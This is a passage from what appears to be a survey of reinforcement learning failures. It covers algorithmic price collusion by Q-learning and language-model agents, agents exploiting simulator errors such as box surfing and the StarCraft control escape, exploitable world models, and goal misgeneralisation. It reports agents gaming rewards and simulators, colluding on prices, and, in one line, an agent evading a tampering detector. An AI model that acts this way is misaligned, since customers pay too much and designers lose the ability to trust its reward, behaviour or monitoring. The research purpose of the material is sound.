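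This difference can matter for millions of steps. In one simulated run of the dilemma, with a discount factor of 0.8, two ordinary Q-learners began with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The averaged equations predict that both probabilities settle near 0.23 within a few hundred steps. Instead, the learners cooperated for about two million steps, stopped, and then fell into a permanent oscillation. Goll and colleagues reproduced this pattern with new equations that weight each entry's average update by the probability of taking the corresponding action. Agents that nearly always cooperate rarely try defecting, so their estimates for defecting stay out of date for a long time. The new equations also show that, at this temperature, the resting point near 0.23 becomes unstable once the discount factor exceeds about 0.75.

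These agents had no memory and could not punish anyone, yet their behaviour would have looked like stable cooperation if the run had stopped after a million steps. They would probably also have passed the test of 100,000 periods without a change. A response to a forced price cut is therefore much better evidence of collusion than stable prices are, since agents without memory could not have responded. Calvano and colleagues considered using deterministic equations but saw little advantage over simulating many runs, because the equations would have to be solved numerically anyway. Goll and colleagues' result suggests an advantage, since the equations can show whether an outcome is permanent or a very long phase.

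### Learners that anticipate each other's updates

All these agents learn independently, treating the other agent as part of the environment. Foerster and colleagues changed this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), where each learner takes into account how its own policy will affect the other's next update. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two policies' parameters and V₁ and V₂ for their returns. An independent learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). The opponent-aware learner adjusts it to raise

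V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η × ∇V₂)

where ∇V₂ is the direction in which the other agent would change its parameters to raise its own return, and η is the size of that step. If agent 1 punishes defection, agent 2's next update moves it towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1. An independent learner gives punishment no credit for this effect.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, independent learners learned to defect, while pairs of opponent-aware learners reached tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. With the payoffs above, defecting once against tit-for-tat and then cooperating again earns 5 + 0 over two rounds, while cooperating throughout earns 3 + 3γ, so tit-for-tat deters a single defection when γ is at least two-thirds. Both kinds of learner played the same game for the same rewards, so designers could not have predicted the outcome from the game and rewards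 alone.

Independent learners don't always defect, however. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes two-player experiments in which the learning rate and discount factor determine whether agents cooperate often, seldom or never. Calvano and colleagues' agents, also independent learners, kept prices high once they could remember the previous period.

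Designers sometimes give two agents a common interest on purpose. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains one agent to build environments such as mazes and two others to solve them. The builder's reward is the second solver's return minus the first's, so the builder and the second solver are allies. This reward favours mazes that are hard for the first solver but still possible to solve. In principle, the allies could also gain from an arbitrary convention, such as always putting the exit behind a red door, until the first solver learned it too. One can see this opportunity in the reward formula, but how long it lasts depends on how fast each agent learns.

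### Disputes about the pricing results

The simulated agents learn very slowly. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed 850,000 periods on average. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares this with the German petrol market, where prices change about once an hour. At that rate a million periods would take 114 years.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms can train their agents in simulation first. They tested the second point by pairing trained agents with new opponents. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of the coordination had been specific to the original pair. The gain then rose quickly and settled somewhat below its original level, with learning complete in less than a tenth of the original time. "Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing" finds that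 more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster in the same market, though only in some runs.

Algorithms that learn faster may not collude with slower ones. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which agents with deep neural networks learned to collude sooner than tabular Q-learners but earned less in the end. When a deep network competed with a tabular learner, it exploited its opponent instead of colluding. Calvano and colleagues list competition between different kinds of algorithm as an open problem.

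The exploration schedule also affects whether agents learn to collude. A rival that sets its prices at random doesn't punish price cuts, so the best response to it can't be a collusive policy. "Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing" concludes that agents can't learn to collude while they are pricing at random. They have to learn it as both explore less, and in the main experiment the researchers gave both the same exploration schedule.

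The results also depend on which table entries the agents update. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a comparison by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022). Agents that learned only from the prices they had charged could keep prices close to the monopoly level. Agents that also calculated what other prices would have earned, and updated those entries too, priced competitively. In the simple dilemma, an agent of the second kind that has just earned 3 can calculate that undercutting would have earned 5 and immediately raise its estimate for undercutting, whereas an agent of the first kind has to try undercutting to find this out.

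The most basic objection is that high prices may not need punishment. *Learning to Charge More* proves that a high price can persist without any punishment, under what it calls naive collusion, and notes that a test for retaliation would miss it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), an audit of the punishment mechanism in Q-learning pricing agents, continues this criticism. Calvano and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which agents without memory restricted output, and so raised prices, even more than agents with memory.

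The objection doesn't hold for Calvano and colleagues' own agents, because they priced almost competitively without memory and retaliated against price cuts with it. In about half the runs, each agent's policy was also a best response to the other's, and on average the agents gave up only 0.2 percent of the profit available. Agents with a different design could still collude naively. Customers pay too much in either case, but the cause affects how long the high prices will last. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to discard algorithms that miss large profits, but a firm has no reason to discard an algorithm whose rival would punish any price cut.

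### Petrol stations, regulators and language models

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. "Learning to Charge More" summarises a study by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that adopting pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. Better judgement of demand should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, so the pattern fits reduced competition, but it doesn't show whether the software learned to punish price cuts. Firms typically don't disclose how their pricing software works. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about how large the threat is in other markets.

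Collusion is also hard to prosecute if it involves no agreement. According to "Learning to Charge More", the US cases brought so far fit the traditional requirement that several parties agreed. A US Senate bill of January 2024, quoted in "Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets" (2024), would ban algorithms that facilitate collusion by using competitors' non-public data, but the simulated agents used only posted prices. The bill also provides for an audit tool. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand the algorithms and test them in a copy of the market, which they cannot do with human managers. "Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets" proposes adding a penalty to the Q-learning update, but finds that any such remedy has to depend on the particular market.

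Language models weaken the objection about learning time, because they can set prices without a long period of trial and error in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had agents built on such models compete in simulated markets. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected those prices. The researchers traced part of the effect to the models' tendency to avoid price wars. The reward and the update rule help little in predicting such an agent's prices, since it isn't learning by reinforcement in the market.

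### What theory predicted about prices

Calvano and colleagues used simulation because they considered their agents too difficult to analyse mathematically. Repeated-game theory still correctly predicted some results before training, including that agents would price almost competitively if they had no memory or cared little about the future, and that more competitors would mean lower prices. Contrary to the theory, the profit gain rose slightly again as the discount factor fell from 0.35 towards 0. The researchers found the particular prices and the gradual return after a punishment only by running the agents.

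The averaged equations predict the course of learning from given starting policies when agents update in large batches. Goll and colleagues built their equations to explain failures of the earlier ones, so they explained the two million steps of cooperation after the fact. Their stability threshold applies to any starting policies and can serve as a prediction for new runs. Neither set of equations covers Calvano and colleagues' agents, whose memory gives them 225 states and whose exploration decreases over time.

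## Agents that exploit errors in the simulator

Like the pricing agents, the agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned by competing against each other. Hiders were rewarded for staying hidden and seekers for finding them, which matched what the designers wanted. But some of the agents' methods depended on physics that exists only in the simulator. An agent can gain reward this way when the simulator's transition model differs from the one the designers meant to build, even if the reward is correct.

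### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in an arena with fixed walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The MuJoCo physics engine simulated the movements. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. At each step, the hiders got a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 40 percent, the seekers couldn't move and nobody got any reward.

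The first exploit appeared in early versions, where the arena had no edge. Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The designers then enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it. After that, the agents went through six stages:

| Episodes of training | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
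| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" on boxes |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

A seeker surfs by climbing a locked ramp, stepping onto a box, grabbing it and riding it to the hiders' fort. This is possible because the simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground, and an object that the agent grabs moves with it. A person standing on a box can't slide it across a room by pulling on it, because the forces between the person and the box cancel. The hiders learned to lock the boxes in response, but their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

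Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. This exploited an error in how MuJoCo calculates contact between objects, whereas box surfing relied on movement rules that worked as written.

### StarCraft and Riverraid

Agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge learned to win battles by letting StarCraft's built-in program control their units. Jakob Foerster, who took part in the experiments, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were going up and the researchers thought training was going as planned. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the "field of control", the area in which the learned policies command the units. Outside it, the built-in program took over and was good enough to win. The team fixed this by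 changing the rules at the boundary so that the program could no longer take over.

Dharna and colleagues place this exploit after the repair of the shield loophole, but Foerster recalls it from the first experiments, which had no shaping rewards. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) describes an unshaped option that gives 1 for winning a battle and −1 for losing. An agent trained on that reward would have gained nothing from letting shields regenerate, so the order of the two exploits is uncertain. If the first experiments used this reward, it was almost exactly the intended one. The simulator did not enforce the condition that the agents do their own fighting.

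The Riverraid case is less clear-cut because Pan and colleagues had deliberately given the agents an imperfect proxy reward, for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the beginning of the level while the simulation keeps running. A stationary plane survives without shooting, so it earns a high proxy reward. An agent trained on the game score would have gained little from the bug, because points come from destroying enemies and passing checkpoints.

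### One wrong probability

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and can take either a shortcut or the long way. The simulator overstates the shortcut's chance of success but is right about the long way:

| Policy | Return in the simulator | Return in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Long way | 0.8 | 0.8 |

One wrong entry in the transition model reverses the choice. A robot trained in this simulator takes the shortcut and earns 0.7 less per trip than it could have. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models T and T′ exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

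J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

where J_T is the return under T. This is a value inversion, as in the definition of hackable rewards, but here the reward stays fixed and the transition model varies. For a game like hide-and-seek, which has no real counterpart, T can be the transition model the designers meant to build.

Some errors are harmless. If the simulator gave the shortcut a probability of 0.5, it would still be wrong by 0.4, but the robot would take the long way. However, training favours whatever the simulator overrates, and with more options, it is more likely to find one that is overrated. Suppose ten shortcuts each succeed with probability 0.7 in reality, and the simulator independently puts each at 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. The errors average zero, but the simulator overrates at least one shortcut with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 percent, and the robot will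 then take an overrated one.

### Why almost every simulator is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that two transition models are exploitable on any set of policies containing an open set, unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for rewards, but their proof doesn't carry over to transition models because the return isn't linear in the transition probabilities.

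The new proof instead uses how the return changes with the policy. In a finite environment, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so it has a definite slope in every direction. If some small change to a policy raises the return under one transition model and lowers it under the other, then small steps forwards and backwards along that change give an inverted pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two returns always rise together there. Because the returns are ratios of polynomials, the same then holds for all policies, so both models give the same ranking. The theorem about rewards follows as a special case. In the example, a robot that takes the shortcut with probability p earns 0.8 + 0.1p in the simulator and 0.8 − 0.7p in reality, so increasing p raises the simulated return and lowers the real one.

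As with rewards, considering only good policies or nearly deterministic ones doesn't avoid the problem. But an inaccurate model can still rank policies correctly. In one of the paper's examples, with three states and policies that differ in a single number, even mixing 30 percent uniform noise into every transition left the ranking unchanged.

The paper also gives a way to turn any case of model exploitation into one of reward hacking. Under the true transition model, compute the visit counts of both policies, and subtract those of the better policy from those of the one the simulator overrated. The differences become a new reward. For the robot, ignoring discounting, this reward is 1 for choosing the shortcut, −1 for choosing the long way, −0.7 for reaching the goal and 0.7 for failing to reach it. The real returns are then

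shortcut = 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.56

long way = −1 − 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = −1.42

A robot trained in a perfect simulator on this strange reward would make the same mistake as one trained in the faulty simulator on the right reward. Designers can't use this construction to repair a simulator, because they would already need to know which policy scores too high in that simulator.

The reverse construction doesn't always exist. Suppose one reward function gives 1 whenever an agent presses a red button and another gives 1 whenever it presses a blue one, regardless of the agent's state. Always pressing red scores higher than always pressing blue under the first reward and lower under the second, so the two rewards are hackable. But neither return depends on which state comes next, so no error in the transition model could reverse either ranking.

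Skalse and colleagues proved that, on a finite set of policies, every reward function has a non-equivalent unhackable partner. This guarantee does not extend to transition models. The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 at every step in either state, another always earns 0, and the third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, so the third policy ranks between the other two under every transition model. Since all transition models give the same ranking, none has a non-equivalent partner.

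Designers choosing among these three policies would choose correctly with any simulator, so this counterexample is less worrying than it may sound. The robot's two routes are better evidence that finite sets offer no protection, because an inversion occurred with only two policies. The paper does not establish which tasks and finite sets would allow a guarantee.

### The simulation lemma and the safe horizon

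Designers usually can't avoid errors altogether, so they need to know how much an error can cost. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits the difference between a policy's return in a simulator and its return in reality. Suppose all rewards are correct and lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. For the robot's shortcut, this share is 0.8. The original limit is

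γδ / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced this with the lowest limit that always holds:

1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

The derivation tracks how much probability the simulator and reality share. Both start in the same state, and each step preserves at least 1 − δ of the overlap, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. In the worst case, all probability outside the overlap earns a reward of 1 per step in one model and 0 in the other. Adding up the discounted differences in reward gives the formula.

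The original lemma in effect adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, for example, its limit is 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. The new limit is about 66. An agent trained in the simulator can lose up to twice the limit, because the simulator may both underestimate the best policy's return and overestimate the return of the policy the agent learns.

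*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the new limit to show when large inversions are impossible. It calls two transition models ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the policies' returns differ by more than ε under each model. This can't happen if the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), is no longer than the "safe horizon".

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

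The reason is that if both differences exceed ε, the simulator's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. H is the horizon at which the limit on the error reaches exactly ε. For ε = 1, which is the most an agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Largest model error δ | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
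| 0.04 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 3 |

Planning about ten times as far therefore requires a model that is a hundred times as accurate.

The formula is hard to apply to a simulator like the one for hide-and-seek, because a single bad entry determines δ. If a surfing seeker moves in the simulator but would stay put under realistic physics, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 2 steps, however accurate the rest of the simulator is. Designers also seldom know δ. If they measure a model's average prediction error on recorded data, a gross error in a rarely visited state hardly affects the result.

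### Learned world models

A learned world model is a neural network trained on records of an environment to predict what will happen next. Researchers can then train an agent on its predictions, which often takes fewer resources than using the environment itself. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom inside such a model. In the initial experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from ever firing in some runs and made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Neither tactic works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such strategies usually lead to states unlike the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. They had also given the agent access to the model's internal state, which made the predictions easier to manipulate.

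*World Models* (2026), a survey, still describes model exploitation as a central concern and warns that methods using the model's gradients to improve a policy can be especially vulnerable. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also uses gradients, but to choose actions, and found little sign of exploitation on a task where the agent swings a two-link pendulum upright. Over ten test episodes for each of three random seeds, the predicted returns were close to the actual ones. The paper attributes this to the agent planning only a short way ahead and replanning after it observes the result of each action, and notes that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

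Short horizons are a common remedy, and the argument behind the simulation lemma shows why. With δ = 0.01 and no discounting, the error over five steps is at most about 0.1 out of a possible return of 5, or 2 percent. Over 100 steps, it can reach 37 percent of the possible return. But an agent that plans only five steps ahead may miss rewards that take longer to reach.

Some methods learn the reward as well as the transitions. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) separates the errors from these two sources and works out how to divide a fixed budget between collecting transitions and labelling rewards. Under the full formula of Lobel and Parr, with a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in every reward changes the return by at most 1, while an error of 0.01 in the transitions can change it by almost 50. Transition errors can have a larger effect because a wrong transition can put the agent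 in the wrong state for all later steps, while a wrong reward affects only one step.

Training on a learned model can still work well, as it did for the penalised recommender of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues.

### Random physics, uncertainty penalties and second simulators

Designers can vary the simulator's physics from episode to episode so that a policy can't rely on one exact setting. If they draw the probability that the shortcut works uniformly between 0.1 and 0.9, it averages 0.5, and the robot takes the long way. But if they are confident in their estimate and draw between 0.85 and 0.95, the average is still 0.9 and the robot still takes the shortcut. Randomisation therefore works best against errors that designers already suspect.

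Baker and colleagues randomised the walls, the rooms, and the numbers of agents and boxes. This didn't prevent box surfing, because the rule for movement was the same in every version. When they randomised less, the agents went through fewer of the six stages, so variety may have helped them reach the exploit.

Another remedy reduces the reward where the model's predictions are uncertain. Designers can measure this uncertainty by training several models and checking how much their predictions differ. If the models' average estimate for the shortcut is 0.9, with a spread of 0.2, subtracting the spread leaves 0.7, which makes the long way better. *Dream-MPC* suggests that using several models could further reduce exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a stricter method from 2020, MOReL, which adds dead ends to the model wherever uncertainty is high. Either approach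 may also keep the agent away from good options that have little data.

These penalties can't correct an error that all the models share. A set of models trained on records of hide-and-seek could all learn to predict box surfing accurately, because the boxes do move that way in MuJoCo. The designers would then see no uncertainty to penalise.

Testing the trained policy in a second simulator can reveal such errors, provided the second simulator doesn't contain them too. If the shortcut succeeds there with its real probability of 0.1, three trial runs will all fail 73 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent of the time if the first simulator was right. The pendulum experiment used essentially this test, but on the actual task instead of a second simulator. In hide-and-seek, another physics engine might well stop ramps from passing through walls, but box surfing would still work if the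 designers copied their movement rules into the new engine.

Designers also have to keep the second simulator out of training. If they adjust an agent until it does well in both simulators, it may exploit faults the two share, much as the agent in REALab learned to get past its tampering detector.

### What the designers expected

The hide-and-seek team correctly predicted some of the agents' behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine, they expected the agents to hide, chase and build forts, but not to surf on boxes. Baker and colleagues also believed that moving and locking the ramps would be the last stage, but two more stages followed. OpenAI acknowledged that its team hadn't known the environment supported some of the strategies.

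Shorter or smaller training runs would probably not have revealed box surfing. It appeared after more than three times as many episodes as the ramp defence, and runs with small batches of data never reached the ramp defence. But the designers could have found it without training an agent, by placing an agent on a box and having it grab the box and push. The two would have moved off together with nothing to push against, which violates conservation of momentum. The StarCraft researchers could likewise have moved units out of the field of control by hand. Instead, they discovered the problem by watching trained agents, as did the researchers who worked on Riverraid and Doom.

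The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* came years after these experiments. Even if the designers had known it, they could have concluded only that some inversion was almost certain to exist. To predict box surfing, they would still have had to compare the movement rules with the physics they intended, because nothing in the reward or the simulator's code marks surfing as an error.

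## Agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

Box surfing depended on a fault in the simulator. An agent can also go wrong when its simulator and reward are both correct, if its training levels don't distinguish the intended goal from others that would earn the same reward.

In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A program therefore generates as many different levels as the researchers need, but it always puts the coin at the far right.

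Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The coin reward was exactly what the designers wanted, unlike the speed reward that led cars to stop on a ramp, and the agents earned less of it when they ignored the coin.

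Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from a loss of skill. It describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which usually does little harm. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent competently followed it and kept losing reward.

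This failure can be hard to detect from success rates. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, but a policy that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. In one level, the coin was behind the trained agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

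### Corners, colours and keys

Running to the right-hand end fits several goals, such as "move right" and "go to the end wall". Langosco and colleagues separated these two by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

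Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they then put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. They also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, and the agent still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek the line, since seeking either the colour or the shape would have earned the reward in training.

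Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, rewarding it only for the chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown on screen as its inventory.

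### Goals that training can't tell apart

In the training levels, a reward for collecting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end would both give 10 on the same step and 0 on every other step. With the same random seed, training on either reward would produce the same network. Its behaviour when the coin is elsewhere therefore depends on the learner's biases, including which features it learns most easily, and on chance effects such as the network's starting values.

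In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how two rewards can differ without changing the return of any possible episode. They can differ by potential-based hints whose potential is zero at the start, and in any way on transitions that never occur in training. The hints are harmless in new levels too. But in training the agent never reaches the right-hand end without a coin being there, so nobody can tell from the training returns how much reward it should get for doing so.

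The ambiguity is larger for a method that infers the reward function from average returns alone. Suppose an action leads to a red or a blue room with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either room has the same average as a reward of 11 for red and −9 for blue. In a new level where the action always leads to the red room, the first reward function gives 1 and the second gives 11. A reinforcement learner receives each reward separately, so it could distinguish the two functions, but a method that uses only the averages could not.

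The same failure can occur when the right and wrong goals differ on only a few training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does badly on the right one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. If at most 2 percent of levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the wrong goal on every level loses at most 0.02 on average, so training may produce that policy. In deployment, where most levels may be distinguishing, the same policy can lose nearly all of the possible return.

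This theorem shows only that the failure is possible. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced it, and moving the coin in more levels helped further. At the success rate Armstrong and colleagues reported, an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 41 percent of levels with a moved coin, so in training it would lose at most 0.8 percent of the available reward. Even this small loss changed what the agent learned. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, with ordinary training, an agent whose cheese was usually in the corner and an agent that collected keys each needed about 10 percent of levels to distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. An agent whose cheese usually lay on a dish needed only about 1 percent.

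### A check before training

Designers can look for this ambiguity before training. They list goals a learner might pick up instead of the intended one, such as "run right", "touch the end wall" or "collect keys", and write a reward for each. For each training level, they find the best policy for each of these rewards and calculate its return under the intended reward. If pursuing a wrong goal earns the full intended return in every level, training can't rule that goal out, and the designers have to add levels where pursuing it earns less.

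In a small maze, a shortest-path algorithm can do these calculations. In a game like CoinRun, designers can write a crude policy for each goal and run it, much as Armstrong and colleagues did with their rightward moves. Designers don't need to separate the wrong goals from each other, and one kind of new level may rule out several at once. For example, a level with the coin on a ledge halfway along counts against both running right and touching the wall.

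Where the designers place the coin matters as well as how often they move it. A right-running agent loses little reward when the coin is on the main path, because it will often hit the coin by accident. If every moved coin lay on a ledge that such an agent always missed, the agent would lose 2 percent of the reward, instead of 0.8 percent, when the coin was moved in 2 percent of levels.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) supports the idea from the opposite direction, by considering an observer who tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. It shows that the right choice of environments can let the observer distinguish rewards that predict the same behaviour in one environment but not in another. In one setting it studies, a small number of environments is enough.

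Levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals may have to vary in more than layout. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where it could also pick up shields against monsters. In episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so the agent learned to favour shields. In tests of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes met situations without monsters and learned to collect apples instead.

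### The written reward as evidence

The check assumes that designers know the correct reward in the levels they add. But they may have written a reward that works in the training environment without considering what it should be elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and only for the environment the designer wrote it for.

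In one example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training map contains dirt, grass and targets, but the map where the robot will work also contains lava, which the designer forgot to penalise. A robot that optimises the reward exactly as written may drive straight through the lava.

The inference starts with an assumption about the designer, who is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in training:

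P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ e^(β × average intended return in training)

Here the average is over the behaviour that the written reward produces, and β measures how reliable the designer is. If β is 0, the written reward carries no information. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of any candidate for the intended reward:

P(candidate | written reward) ∝ P(candidate) × e^(β × candidate's average return in training) / Z

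Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without it, a candidate that assigned a high reward to everything would look likely whatever the designer wrote.

In these calculations, each candidate gives a weight to every kind of terrain, and its return is found by multiplying each weight by how often the robot visits that terrain, then adding the results. The robot never visits lava in training, so the weight for lava is always multiplied by zero, including in Z. The written reward therefore doesn't change how likely each possible weight for lava is.

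Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 20, each step subtracts 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to three possible rewards for crossing the lava. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses the lava once, while the detour takes 10 steps.

| Reward for crossing the lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 10 |
| 0 | 14 | 10 |
| −10 | 4 | 10 |
| Average | 14 | 10 |

A robot that maximises the average return drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case return. Here it takes the detour, whose worst-case return is 10, compared with 4 for the route through the lava. However, the robot would take the detour even if the unfamiliar terrain were gold. They suggest that the robot could ask the designer in such cases.

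In simulation, the robot avoided lava much more reliably with this method than when it followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when the designer had no category for lava and the robot received only 50 numbers describing each patch of ground. It worked less well when the written reward depended on a program that classified the ground first, because the program could misclassify lava as a target. The method also requires a planner that can solve each environment, and it can't be expected to work if none of the candidate rewards the robot considers is close to the intended one.

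Inverse Reward Design would not directly fix the CoinRun agent, which has learned a policy and doesn't use a reward function when it plays a new level. Armstrong and colleagues tried something similar by inferring candidate rewards and then training on them. Their software compared the rewarded images from training with images from 50 new levels, which came without rewards, and produced two candidates, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.42 percent of levels. When a person chose the coin candidate by picking one of two images, the rate rose to 71.70 percent, so the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm belongs to a company that hasn't published it, and the test covers only one game.

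### Training on the levels with the greatest regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for distinguishing levels without using a list of wrong goals. They use regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. A second program, the adversary, chooses training levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce that regret.

If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of levels, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, but its regret in those levels may be close to 1. The adversary will then keep choosing those levels until the agent learns to find the cheese.

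If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level at once, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average return is within ε of the best possible for any mix of levels in deployment. This guarantee requires that the adversary can choose the relevant levels and that the reward is correct in them. The proof also assumes that the adversary finds the greatest regret exactly, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to the adversary's error.

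In practice, the adversary keeps a store of levels where it estimates that regret is high. PLR can store only levels from the ordinary level generator, while ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels. When cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal if 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10 percent. ACCEL with exact regret values learned the right goal in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only if its changes could create them.

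Designers can rarely calculate regret exactly, so a common estimate replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. In the task with keys and chests, agents rarely achieved high returns by chance in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, so the estimate was too low where regret mattered most. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. PAIRED uses a second solver to estimate the best return, but the builder and that solver may then cooperate.

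When an agent can't see the whole level, some regret can be unavoidable. For example, if cheese lies behind one of two identical doors, no policy can always choose the right one. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that the adversary may then keep choosing levels where the agent can't improve, so the agent stops learning in the others. The paper proposes a refinement that lets learning continue.

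### Estimating the learner's biases

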